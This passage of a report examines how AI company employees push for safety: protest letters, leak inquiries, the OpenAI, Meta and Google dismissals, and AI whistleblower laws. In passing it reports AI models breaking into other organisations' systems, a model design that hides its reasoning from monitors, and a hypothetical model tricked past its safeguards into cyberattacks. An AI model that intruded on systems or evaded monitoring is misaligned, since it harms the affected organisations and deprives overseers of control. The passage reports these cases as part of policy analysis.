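| November 24 | Axios reports on employees' fears about unreleased models | No direct link to Coxon or the letter is known |

The best evidence that Coxon influenced Amodei comes from a personal blog post, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), which quotes Amodei as saying that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. If the quotation is accurate, Amodei was responding to Coxon, but he may already have held the same view. He had signed the July letter more than six weeks earlier, and in June Anthropic had published research calling for tools to control the pace of development. Coxon may have affected the timing or tone of the essay, which proposed outside evaluators and coordination between developers, without changing Amodei's mind.

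It is similarly unclear whether growing concern among employees helped cause the pauses in training that summer. Nolan thinks it did, but both companies paused while investigating how their models had broken into other organisations' systems, which was reason enough on its own.

### Anonymous accounts of a divided staff

In September Reuters also reported on *From Inside*, a collection of video testimonies. Colleagues can learn more from a testimony than from a signature, because the speaker has to explain their concern. The timing is not evidence that Coxon's resignation prompted the videos, or that the videos changed anyone's position inside a company.

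The November leak to Axios about unreleased models also revealed that many employees no longer believed their companies could release these models safely, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Multiple employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

That complaint seems to conflict with Marks's claim that the most senior people worry most. Both could be true if executives are frightened but keep launching systems because they expect a rival to build them anyway. Employees who see the launches continue may then conclude that their leaders do not understand the danger. It is also possible, given Coxon's remark about private fear, that executives hide their concern from junior staff as well as from the press.

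However, the main division Mills describes is among the insiders themselves. Some thought researchers could work out how to control the models, while others wanted companies to stop training new ones. They also debated whether to keep the most powerful models for internal use.

For a reformer, such a story has mixed effects. Employees who doubt the safety of a release learn from it that many colleagues share their doubts, and they know that their colleagues have read it too. But it also shows that the doubters want different remedies. An employee who would join fifty colleagues in asking for a delay might never join a campaign to end training. The number of colleagues an employee needs to see join first depends on the request. Executives can also grant the mildest request, which satisfies the employees who wanted only that and leaves the others isolated.

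Anonymous accounts are also a poor guide to how many people agree. Two dozen sources are a tiny fraction of the roughly 16,000 employees that LinkedIn listed for the two companies in July, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. The sources may well be right that "many" employees share their view, but people who talk to journalists probably talk mostly to like-minded colleagues.

In response to the story, OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. It is unclear whether employees' objections led to either decision.

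### The letter that brought Altman back

Visible agreement can also strengthen the executives reformers are trying to restrain. On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter warning that they might leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

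The directors had given employees almost no evidence for their decision. Employees knew that the board had suddenly removed a popular chief executive and that the company might collapse. In 2024 Helen Toner, one of the three directors who left, said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she had been able to say this in November 2023 and support it with documents, some employees might have hesitated to sign.

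Many also stood to lose a lot of money because the crisis put a planned share sale in doubt. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. An employee could sincerely want Altman back for that reason alone, without having any view on whether he took safety seriously.

Some of the agreement may itself have been preference falsification. As more employees signed, those who had not signed became more conspicuous, and Business Insider later reported that employees had felt pressure from colleagues to sign. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the letter although he had voted as a director to dismiss Altman. He said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions, so he may have changed his mind, but his signature alone does not show whether he had or was trying to limit the damage.

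The letter made it common knowledge that more than 90% of the staff had publicly taken Altman's side. After that, an employee who still doubted him could not criticise the chief executive without also opposing nearly everyone in the office. About 3% of OpenAI's employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* in its first day, with the company's endorsement. The two letters asked for very different things, and the one supporting Altman concerned an emergency that threatened everyone's job. But an executive who wants to know what the staff will fight for has reason to give that letter more weight, because more than 700 people signed it.

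## Secrecy, dismissals and departures after disclosure

Public pressure to fix an unsafe practice tends to help the employees who had already objected to it. But when internal documents have been leaked to the press, leaders also want to find the source and prevent further leaks. Because of the measures they take, reformers can lose their influence, their jobs or their access to information, even if they disclosed nothing.

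### Threat and rigidity

Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton gave the classic account of how organisations react to danger in *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981). They reviewed research on individuals, groups and organisations, and argued that threat affects all three in similar ways. People under threat take in less information and rely more on what they already believe. Control moves to fewer and more senior people. The organisation then falls back on its most practised response, which may work against a familiar danger but often fails against a new one.

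Public disclosure could shut an internal critic out of safety discussions at an AI company even if nobody wanted to punish the critic. Suppose a newspaper reveals that a safety test was too short, and the chief executive moves all discussion of testing from a channel that 200 employees can read to a weekly meeting of six executives. A researcher who had been arguing for longer tests in that channel can no longer see the results or reply to the people who decide, even though the public has started to agree with the researcher.

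Staw and colleagues argued that a group tends to rally behind its leader when it blames an outside enemy for its trouble, but may replace the leader when it blames its own failings. The effect of a disclosure may therefore depend largely on whether employees are angrier about the unsafe practice or about the leak. In the police departments where bribery scandals brought in reforming chiefs, nobody could blame outsiders for the corruption.

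Staw and colleagues based their theory on other people's studies, which were not about leaks. Research on risky decisions also gives some reason to expect the reverse of what the theory predicts. People facing a loss often take risks to avoid it, so a desperate company might try a bold reform.

### How a leak inquiry reaches critics

A leak inquiry can remove reformers even if it is looking only for the source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 500 employees could have seen a leaked document and that one of them leaked it. Twenty of the 500 are known critics of the company's safety practices. Security staff guess that a critic is ten times as likely to be the source as any other employee. On that guess, the chance that the source is one of the critics is

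(20 × 10) / (20 × 10 + 480 × 1) ≈ 29%.

It makes sense to start with the 20 critics because they are only 4% of the group, but each has about a 1.5% chance of being the source, and at least 19 are innocent.

Investigators who search 20 critics' phones will also find violations they were not looking for. If 15% of all employees have broken some rule about messaging, about three of the critics will have done so, and the company can dismiss them for real violations. About 72 other employees have also broken a messaging rule but keep their jobs because nobody searched their phones. The company has then lost 15% of its critics without finding the source, and everyone involved can truthfully say they did not punish anybody for criticism.

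Software may make it easier to find the sources of leaks. In February 2026 The Information reported, citing one anonymous source, that OpenAI's security team had built a custom version of ChatGPT with access to the company's internal Slack messages, email and documents. According to AIWI's summary, the team gave the tool news articles, which it compared with internal communications to identify who had access to the leaked information.

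A tool like this could in principle be fairer than a security officer's hunch, since it can work without information about who has complained. But when the leaked story is about a safety practice, the tool could still cast suspicion on reformers, because the employees who have read and written most about that practice are often the ones trying to change it. It is not known whether OpenAI used the tool in its later inquiries.

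### Survey evidence on retaliation

Surveys show that punishment for reporting wrongdoing is common, though their estimates vary widely. The sociologists Joyce Rothschild and Terance Miethe studied several hundred American employees for *Whistle-Blower Disclosures and Management Retaliation* (1999). Of the whistleblowers, 69% said they had lost their jobs or had to retire, and 64% said employers had blacklisted them from other jobs in their field. 68% said supervisors had begun to monitor them more closely, and 69% said colleagues had criticised or avoided them.

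Rothschild and Miethe found that no personal characteristic or method of reporting reliably protected whistleblowers from retaliation. Retaliation was most severe when the misconduct was systematic and part of how the organisation made money. This is discouraging for employees who want longer safety tests, because quick releases are central to an AI company's business. But the sample was not random, and whistleblowers whose reports ended badly are probably easier for researchers to find.

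A much larger survey of US federal employees found a lower rate. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears their appeals, surveyed about 42,000 of them in 2010. Among those who had reported wrongdoing and believed others knew they had, roughly a third said they had suffered reprisals or been threatened with them. The board found about the same share in 1992.

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American research and membership organisation, found that 79% of US employees who reported misconduct in 2020 said they had suffered retaliation, up from 44% in 2017. Its definition of retaliation includes milder treatment, such as a cold shoulder from colleagues. The steep rise is also hard to take at face value because the pandemic had disrupted many workplaces.

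All three surveys counted people who had reported something, so they do not show how employers treated colleagues who shared the reporter's views but said nothing. That is what an internal reformer has to worry about after someone else's leak.

AIWI attributes the growing number of anonymous disclosures to fear of retaliation. If AIWI is right, retaliation partly backfires on companies, because it leads critics to disclose anonymously, which puts everyone with access to the information under suspicion instead of one named person.

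### Meta after Frances Haugen

Meta, then called Facebook, is a rare case where these effects can be followed over several years. Frances Haugen, a product manager who worked on political misinformation, copied thousands of pages of internal research and discussion before she left in May 2021. Most employees could read many of these pages on the company's internal network. Newspapers began publishing stories based on the documents that September, and Haugen identified herself on television on October 3.

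Within two weeks of her television interview, the company began limiting some internal discussion groups about platform safety and elections to fewer employees. According to *The New York Times*, an engineering director told staff that leaks had taken such work out of context. Employees elsewhere in the company who had followed the safety teams' findings could now see fewer of them, although they had leaked nothing, and the researchers lost readers who might have supported them.

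The director had a point about context. According to the best-known slide, Instagram worsened body image for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had body image problems, which is a narrower finding but still a troubling one.

In September 2025, current and former Meta employees made more serious allegations and gave Congress a large set of documents. They said Meta had changed its rules for research on sensitive subjects, including children and harassment, about six weeks after Haugen's disclosures. According to *The Washington Post*, lawyers suggested that researchers limit the company's risk by involving a lawyer, so that legal privilege might keep their communications out of court, or by describing their findings more vaguely and avoiding words such as "illegal".

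Two of the former employees, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, had researched Meta's virtual reality products and testified before a Senate subcommittee. Sattizahn said his manager had ordered the deletion of a recording in which a German teenager described adults making sexual advances to his younger brother in virtual reality.

Meta denied the allegations and said that its critics had combined a few examples to fit a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies of social issues in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, some of them on young people's safety. It also said that privacy rules require companies to delete data about children under 13 if they collect it without a parent's consent.

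The 180 studies are good evidence that research continued, but they do not show what lawyers removed from it or how many proposals researchers dropped. Privacy law could explain a deleted recording, but it hardly explains the advice to write vaguely. An ordinary legal explanation for that advice is that Meta faced lawsuits in which a frank memo could become evidence. The motive may matter less to a reformer inside the company than the result, which is that a vaguely worded finding is harder to use in an argument with an executive.

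Meta may already have been wary of its own research a year before Haugen's disclosures. Court filings unsealed in November 2025 allege that the company stopped a study in 2020 after finding that people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. Meta says the study's method was flawed. If the allegation is true, Haugen's disclosures could have increased this wariness but did not start it.

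Former OpenAI employees also say they faced tighter limits on what they could publish. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over which research on the risks of very powerful AI was appropriate to publish. Fortune (2024) also reported that Miles Brundage, who led a team on preparing for such systems, left in October 2024 after more than six years and complained of increasingly restrictive limits on his published research. AIWI lists a later case in which at least two researchers quit because OpenAI had become more guarded about studies of AI's economic harms. Leaks may have contributed to this caution, but a company with more customers and investors also has more to lose from a candid paper.

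### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed on October 1, 2026 were among the most visible internal reformers in the industry. Before joining OpenAI, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak co-led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve people's ability to read a model's reasoning. Jasmine Wang, a co-author of the paper, later coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up, according to the three researchers. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in.

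All three had also criticised the industry in public. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Mowshowitz quotes a post in which Balesni, then an OpenAI employee, put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very glad that he was allowed to say so.

The inquiry began after The Information claimed on September 1 that Astra, a new model, used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the story confused. Within weeks the company told staff that it was looking for a leak. Security officers called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones, according to The Wall Street Journal. The officers found that some of the three had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt,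 the outside researcher who had helped METR. Balesni says the officers named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

About a week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. They say they never received a written explanation, and the reasons they report hearing differ:

| Researcher | Reason the researcher reports | Researcher's reply | OpenAI's public response |
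|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Communicating with METR through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job | Signal was not approved, but its use was not the only reason |
| Mikita Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and he removed company secrets first | The company's concerns went beyond contact with evaluators |
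| Jasmine Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, and reported at once that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake | The access itself was not a problem |

The researchers then sent a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees and posted it on X. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time and coordinated with directors and senior executives when dealing with outsiders, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They denied being the source of the Astra story. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models and to let its safety researchers keep talking openly with outside researchers. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations.

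OpenAI rejects the claim that it punished anyone for advocating safety. On October 9 its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces the statement, in which they also praised the three researchers' work and promised to stay forgiving of good-faith mistakes. They gave no details, saying they generally keep employment matters private. KJZZ reports that OpenAI told NPR each of the three had broken policies more than once, and that the mishandled information went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. An internal memo said the company "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations.

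Some of the evidence supports OpenAI. The company had tolerated blunt public criticism from at least two of the three and had given Korbak a sensitive role. Balesni and Korbak do not deny using disappearing messages, and an employer may have good legal reasons not to publish what it found on an employee's phone. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is plausible. But in a dispute, the company cannot check what the messages said, and the researchers cannot use them to show that they were harmless.

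Other evidence makes OpenAI's account harder to accept. Korbak and Balesni each report reasons that concern contact with outside safety organisations, which had been part of their work. In an earlier disputed case, in April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that the company also held against him a warning he had sent the board about poor security.

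The public still does not know who the source of the Astra story was, whether any of the three leaked confidential information, or what the undisclosed violations were. It would help most to know whether other employees did the same things and kept their jobs. OpenAI says that many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. If some of them also used Signal and the company did not look at their phones, it could have been genuinely enforcing a rule, but mainly against critics.

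Balesni has raised a possibility between retaliation and justified dismissal. He wrote that part of him wished the firings had come only from a badly run investigation, paranoia and lack of sleep after a difficult summer, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. That explanation is close to what threat-rigidity theory would predict. By September, OpenAI's leaders had faced the Hugging Face attack, METR's report and a leak about their newest model within about two months.

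Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang worried that employees would be too afraid to tell auditors what was really going on. These reports all come from the people OpenAI dismissed, and Mowshowitz noted that current employees had not commented. They may have stayed silent out of fear, or out of ordinary reluctance to discuss colleagues' dismissals.

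The dismissals could have a chilling effect even if OpenAI is entirely right about what the three did. Employees can see that three people who worked with outsiders or criticised the pace of AI lost their jobs on the same afternoon for undisclosed violations. Mowshowitz argues that statements of support for open discussion cannot fix this, because OpenAI would make them whether or not it meant them. Employees would be more likely to be convinced by something OpenAI would be reluctant to do if it were insincere, such as promoting someone who had worked closely with outside critics.

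On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions. They asked, among other things, what the three had shared and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for talking to safety groups. Their letter also cited a report that two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Constantin, the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI had until November 13 to answer and does not appear to have published a reply.

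OpenAI engaged METR as one of four outside assessors in November, so Balesni's fear that it would use the dismissals to end their relationship did not come true. However, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) confirms that Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on the approved list, even if the employee approaches Apollo first. An employee who is afraid of managers would probably not do so. OpenAI says it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

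### When reformers leave

Many reformers lose their position through resignation or a reorganisation of their team rather than dismissal. Google's treatment of its AI ethics researchers involved all three. In late 2020 managers told Timnit Gebru, who led the Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru set conditions for agreeing and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google did not meet them. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's record on diversity. Google told her it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but she says it fired her.

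More than 2,600 Google employees signed a letter supporting Gebru, and chief executive Sundar Pichai promised a review. In February 2021 Google put its responsible AI research under Marian Croak, an engineer and vice president. The next day it dismissed Mitchell, who had been searching her old emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Samy Bengio, the manager who had supported both women, resigned that spring.

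Croak later said that Google would double its AI ethics staff to 200. The ethics work gained money and a senior head but lost its two best-known critics. A larger staff helps reformers only if its members can publish and argue as freely as Gebru and Mitchell had tried to. The disputed paper was published in March 2021 and became one of the most widely discussed papers on language models. Google's attempt to suppress it probably increased its readership.

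OpenAI lost safety staff over several months. The company had created its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised the team a fifth of its computing power. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported that by mid-May 2024, eight employees known for their concern about safety had recently left, including the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. Leike wrote that his team had been short of computing power and that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities for some time. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its work into other research groups.

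Four of the eight appear not to have signed the November 2023 letter demanding Sam Altman's return, which only about 5% of all employees had declined to sign. The numbers are tiny, but people who had already stood apart from their colleagues seem to have been disproportionately likely to leave. Two of the eight, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov, were dismissed over the alleged leaks, and the others presumably left for various reasons.

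OpenAI created another team, Mission Alignment, in September 2024 to promote the company's stated mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone. It had seven members. In October 2025 its head, Joshua Achiam, publicly criticised OpenAI's broad subpoenas to non-profit organisations that opposed it. OpenAI closed the team in February 2026 and made Achiam its "chief futurist", so he kept a senior title. No known evidence links his criticism to the closure, which OpenAI described as routine reorganisation. AIWI counts Mission Alignment as the second safety team OpenAI dissolved in under two years, although it seems to have had less to do with testing or controlling models than Superalignment did.

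Safety teams often seem to be in decline before anyone speaks out. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter in which executives hire idealistic staff to build safeguards, lose interest and gradually cut the funding. Some of the staff go public only after this, and the company then dissolves the team in a reorganisation. Leike's complaint about computing power fits this pattern. In such cases, disclosure may bring forward the end of a team that was already losing influence.

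Departures can still help the people who remain. Lawfare argued that the exits of Sutskever and Leike made it harder to dismiss the board's earlier conflict with Altman as ordinary corporate politics, since few places offered researchers worried about AI risk as much as OpenAI did. Brundage expected to be more persuasive outside the industry, because people often dismiss insiders' warnings as hype. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues more broadly that objections, resignations and publicity have achieved a good deal with modest effort. He thinks this is partly because companies fear that their own staff will come to see them as the bad guys.

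A company's fear of resignations gives reformers influence only while it still employs people it is afraid to lose. Someone who resigns can no longer threaten to leave, and fewer people remain to raise the next objection. The publicity from a resignation may last a few weeks, whereas a researcher who stays can raise a concern before every launch.

The gain from leaving is most likely to exceed the loss when the company no longer listens to the reformer, or when the reformer can reveal something that outsiders can check. Kokotajlo had lost confidence in OpenAI, and his refusal of its exit terms helped expose a contract that the company soon had to change. Leike, by his own account, was no longer getting what he asked for. OpenAI's dismissals of Balesni and Korbak in October 2026 look like a much greater loss, whatever the reasons for them, because people with power were still listening to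 both. Balesni had recently discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and Korbak was working directly with METR.

### The case for secrecy

AI companies have better reasons for secrecy than avoiding embarrassment. A stolen design saves a rival work and could let the thief build a version of the model without its safeguards. Five people familiar with OpenAI told *The Indian Express* that employees had complained for years about weak security, and that outsiders, including foreign governments, could have obtained sensitive technical information relatively easily. Anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects, according to *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*.

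On October 13, 2026, the Justice Department announced that agents had arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a former OpenAI engineer, and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The charge is unproven and the arrest came after the three dismissals, but it shows why a security team might worry about its own staff. Aschenbrenner's warning to the board suggests that some employees who worry about safety also want more secrecy.

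Publishing a dangerous technique can also spread it. After the Astra story, Pachocki said he feared a race to build models that nobody could monitor. If a design makes models more powerful but harder to read, the public learns of the danger from a leak, but rivals also learn what to try. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors.

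Secrecy may protect internal debate. Researchers who expect their memos to appear in a newspaper have reason to write fewer of them, or to write them vaguely, as Meta's lawyers allegedly advised. Companies can also use this argument to keep reformers from reading anything, but it supports restrictions on who may publish internal discussions much better than restrictions on who may join them.

Some controls would protect valuable designs without hindering reformers much. A company could limit access to model files, code and training methods to the people who need them, and let most employees see test results and safety arguments. Balesni's proposal suggests that this is practical, because he removed OpenAI's secrets and still had something worth discussing with an outsider. This approach works less well when the design itself is the danger, a problem that a person familiar with the evaluators'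 negotiations also described to Reuters.

How a company investigates leaks also matters. In the earlier example, security staff began with 20 critics because 500 people could have seen the document. If access records narrowed the list to 30, the company could question all 30 in the same way, whatever their opinions. It could also agree in advance to treat any minor violations it found as it would treat anyone else's, which would stop investigators from using the search for a source to find fault with critics.

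Before dismissing an employee who works on safety, OpenAI could give written reasons to that employee and to a reviewer outside the management chain. Its Safety and Security Committee would be a natural reviewer, since the committee's directors depend on such employees for information. The committee could check whether other people had kept their jobs after doing the same thing, without publishing any private evidence.

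Better records also expose reformers. A log of who copied a document includes employees who copied it for a regulator as well as those who copied it for a journalist, and the company's security staff may be unable to tell them apart.

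## Legal protection and reporting channels

A company that promises not to punish honest criticism can break that promise with few consequences unless its employees can enforce it. Whistleblower law lets employees sue over retaliation, which makes speaking up less risky for them. It can also make an internal warning harder to ignore, because managers know that the employee can take it elsewhere.

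In a hypothetical case, repairing a safety test costs $10 million and an official investigation would cost the company $100 million. If managers see only a 2% chance that an employee they ignore will go to the authorities, the expected cost of ignoring the employee is $2 million, so they do nothing. If legal protection raises that chance to 20%, the expected cost rises to $20 million and they repair the test. The employee gets the change without reporting anything outside the company, so the number of reports to officials would understate the effect of a law that works this way.

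The force of a threat to report unsafe practices depends on what officials can do with the report. If no rule governs the length of a safety test, an agency that learns of a short one may have no power to act, and managers will know this.

### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers come from legal conduct. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a company whose tests show that its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks once a user tricks it past its safeguards. Under pressure from rivals, the company adds weak protections, releases the model and misrepresents the test results. It is uncertain whether any of this is illegal, so an employee who confidentially gave the results to a government agency might have had no legal remedy if the company fired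 them.

Some workers already have broader protection. Federal government employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public even if nobody has broken a law, and railway workers may report hazardous conditions. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes New York as an exception among the states because it protects private employees who report dangers as well as violations. An AI researcher's rights may therefore depend on which state their office is in.

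Financial law partly fills the gap. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* points out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of listed companies who report securities fraud. Anthropic now has public shareholders, so an employee who thought it had misled them about a safety test might be protected. But the dispute would be about what the company told investors, and a company that openly admitted to a short test would face little legal risk.

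### The Right to Warn letter

The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements brought public attention to this gap in whistleblower protection. On June 4, 2024, less than three weeks after Vox's first story on the agreements, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity".

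The letter asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity that people had already earned
- to give current and former staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- to let staff raise such concerns with the public as well, as long as they protected trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

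Companies could have granted all of this without new legislation. Bullock and Arnold credit the exit agreements with helping to convince lawmakers that legislation was needed. California's legislature was already considering SB 1047, an AI safety bill with whistleblower provisions, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53. In the U.S. Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025. The letter did not influence the European rule, because the European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024, before the letter was published.

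### Three laws compared

Article 87 of the EU AI Act is a single sentence that applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, so most of its content comes from the directive and the national laws that implement it.

| | California's SB 53 | Article 87 of the EU AI Act | Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
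| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats the purpose of its rules | Breaches of federal law, security flaws that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom | Managers, certain colleagues who can investigate, California's attorney general and federal authorities | The company and public authorities, or the public in limited circumstances | Managers, colleagues who can act on the report, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
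| Main remedies | A lawsuit, with legal fees for a successful employee and early court orders against retaliation | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal costs |
| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force since August 2026 | Not passed |

The main criticism of SB 53 is that lawmakers narrowed it until it covered few people and few dangers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments restricted who was eligible and weakened the safeguards. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that SB 1047 had defined employees more broadly and set a lower threshold for what they could report. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single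 incident. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

The law protects only safety staff, which excludes many people who could notice a danger. Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining at Anthropic, so he would probably not have been protected even if he had taken his warning to the attorney general.

Whistleblower protection can depend on how a law defines who is covered. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress later closed this gap. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) use this history to argue that the federal AI bill should cover the staff of outside evaluators. A METR employee who saw a developer misreport its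 test results would not clearly be protected against that developer, because METR is the employer.

### One engineer under each law

Suppose an engineer in San Francisco tests new models for dangerous hacking skills. Her managers cut the test from six weeks to one so that they can meet a launch date. No law sets a minimum length. The shortened test finds nothing alarming, but she thinks it was too short to find anything.

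California's general whistleblower law would probably not help her, because she cannot point to a violation. SB 53 covers her as a safety tester, but protects her only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific danger of catastrophe. Her complaint is that nobody has tested the model well enough to know. The employee in Bullock and Arnold's example has a stronger case because he already has an alarming test result. Employees therefore have less evidence to qualify for protection when their company does less testing.

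SB 53 offers her another route, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If her company's framework promises six weeks of testing, the shorter test breaks the law and she may report it as a violation. If the framework promises only "appropriate" testing, a violation is much harder to show. Internal reformers who help write these frameworks can therefore strengthen their colleagues' legal position by insisting on specific commitments.

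An employee could also report a safety concern inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to let covered employees report anonymously, to update them every month on the investigation, and to share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. The company's leaders would therefore see the concern, but a model may launch well before the next quarterly report.

Her prospects would be better if she worked in the company's Dublin office. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art. A one-week test may not meet that standard, so a practice lawful in California could be a reportable breach in Europe. She could go to the authorities without trying the company first. If they failed to act in time, or the danger was imminent, the EU whistleblower directive could protect her even if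 she went to the press. From San Francisco she could still send a report to the EU's AI Office, but European law would probably not stop an American employer from dismissing her.

The federal bill would protect her if she reasonably believed that the company had failed to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger, even if she could not show a risk to 50 lives or $1 billion. She would still have to explain what the danger was, and Bullock and Arnold expect that highly speculative fears would not qualify. Gitau and colleagues object to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. The company could argue that the one-week test was an appropriate response. They recommend deleting the phrase, so that an employee would need to show only the danger.

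None of the American laws would clearly protect an internal reformer who took a concern to METR or another private evaluator. This is a serious gap, because evaluators now work inside the companies and may understand the complaint better than a prosecutor would. Contact with outside safety organisations was also at issue in OpenAI's October dismissals. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Newsom signed two laws in September that set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. Lawmakers could later add certified evaluators to the list of people who can receive protected disclosures.

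### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely admit to punishing an employee for raising a concern. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee. She denies this. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and her former colleagues may not be able to either.

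SB 53 and the federal bill make retaliation cases easier for employees to win by requiring them to show only that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Under the EU directive, an employee who shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm does not have to prove that the report led to the harm. The employer must show that it had another, justified reason. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to include a similar presumption that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation.

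An AI researcher who wins a case may still end up much poorer. For example, an employee who earns $300,000 a year in salary and $1 million a year in equity loses $2.6 million over two years out of work. Double back pay on the salary alone comes to $1.2 million, less than half of that loss. The bill also allows compensatory damages, which might cover the rest, but Gitau and colleagues say that courts have not settled how to treat unvested equity. They also warn that the bill does not mention immigration status. An employee who needs the job to stay in the country may have to leave long before a court rules.

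### The federal bill after the elections

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a Senate shortcut that any one senator can block. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on November 5, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills from the fast track in September. Grassley's bill may have been one of them.

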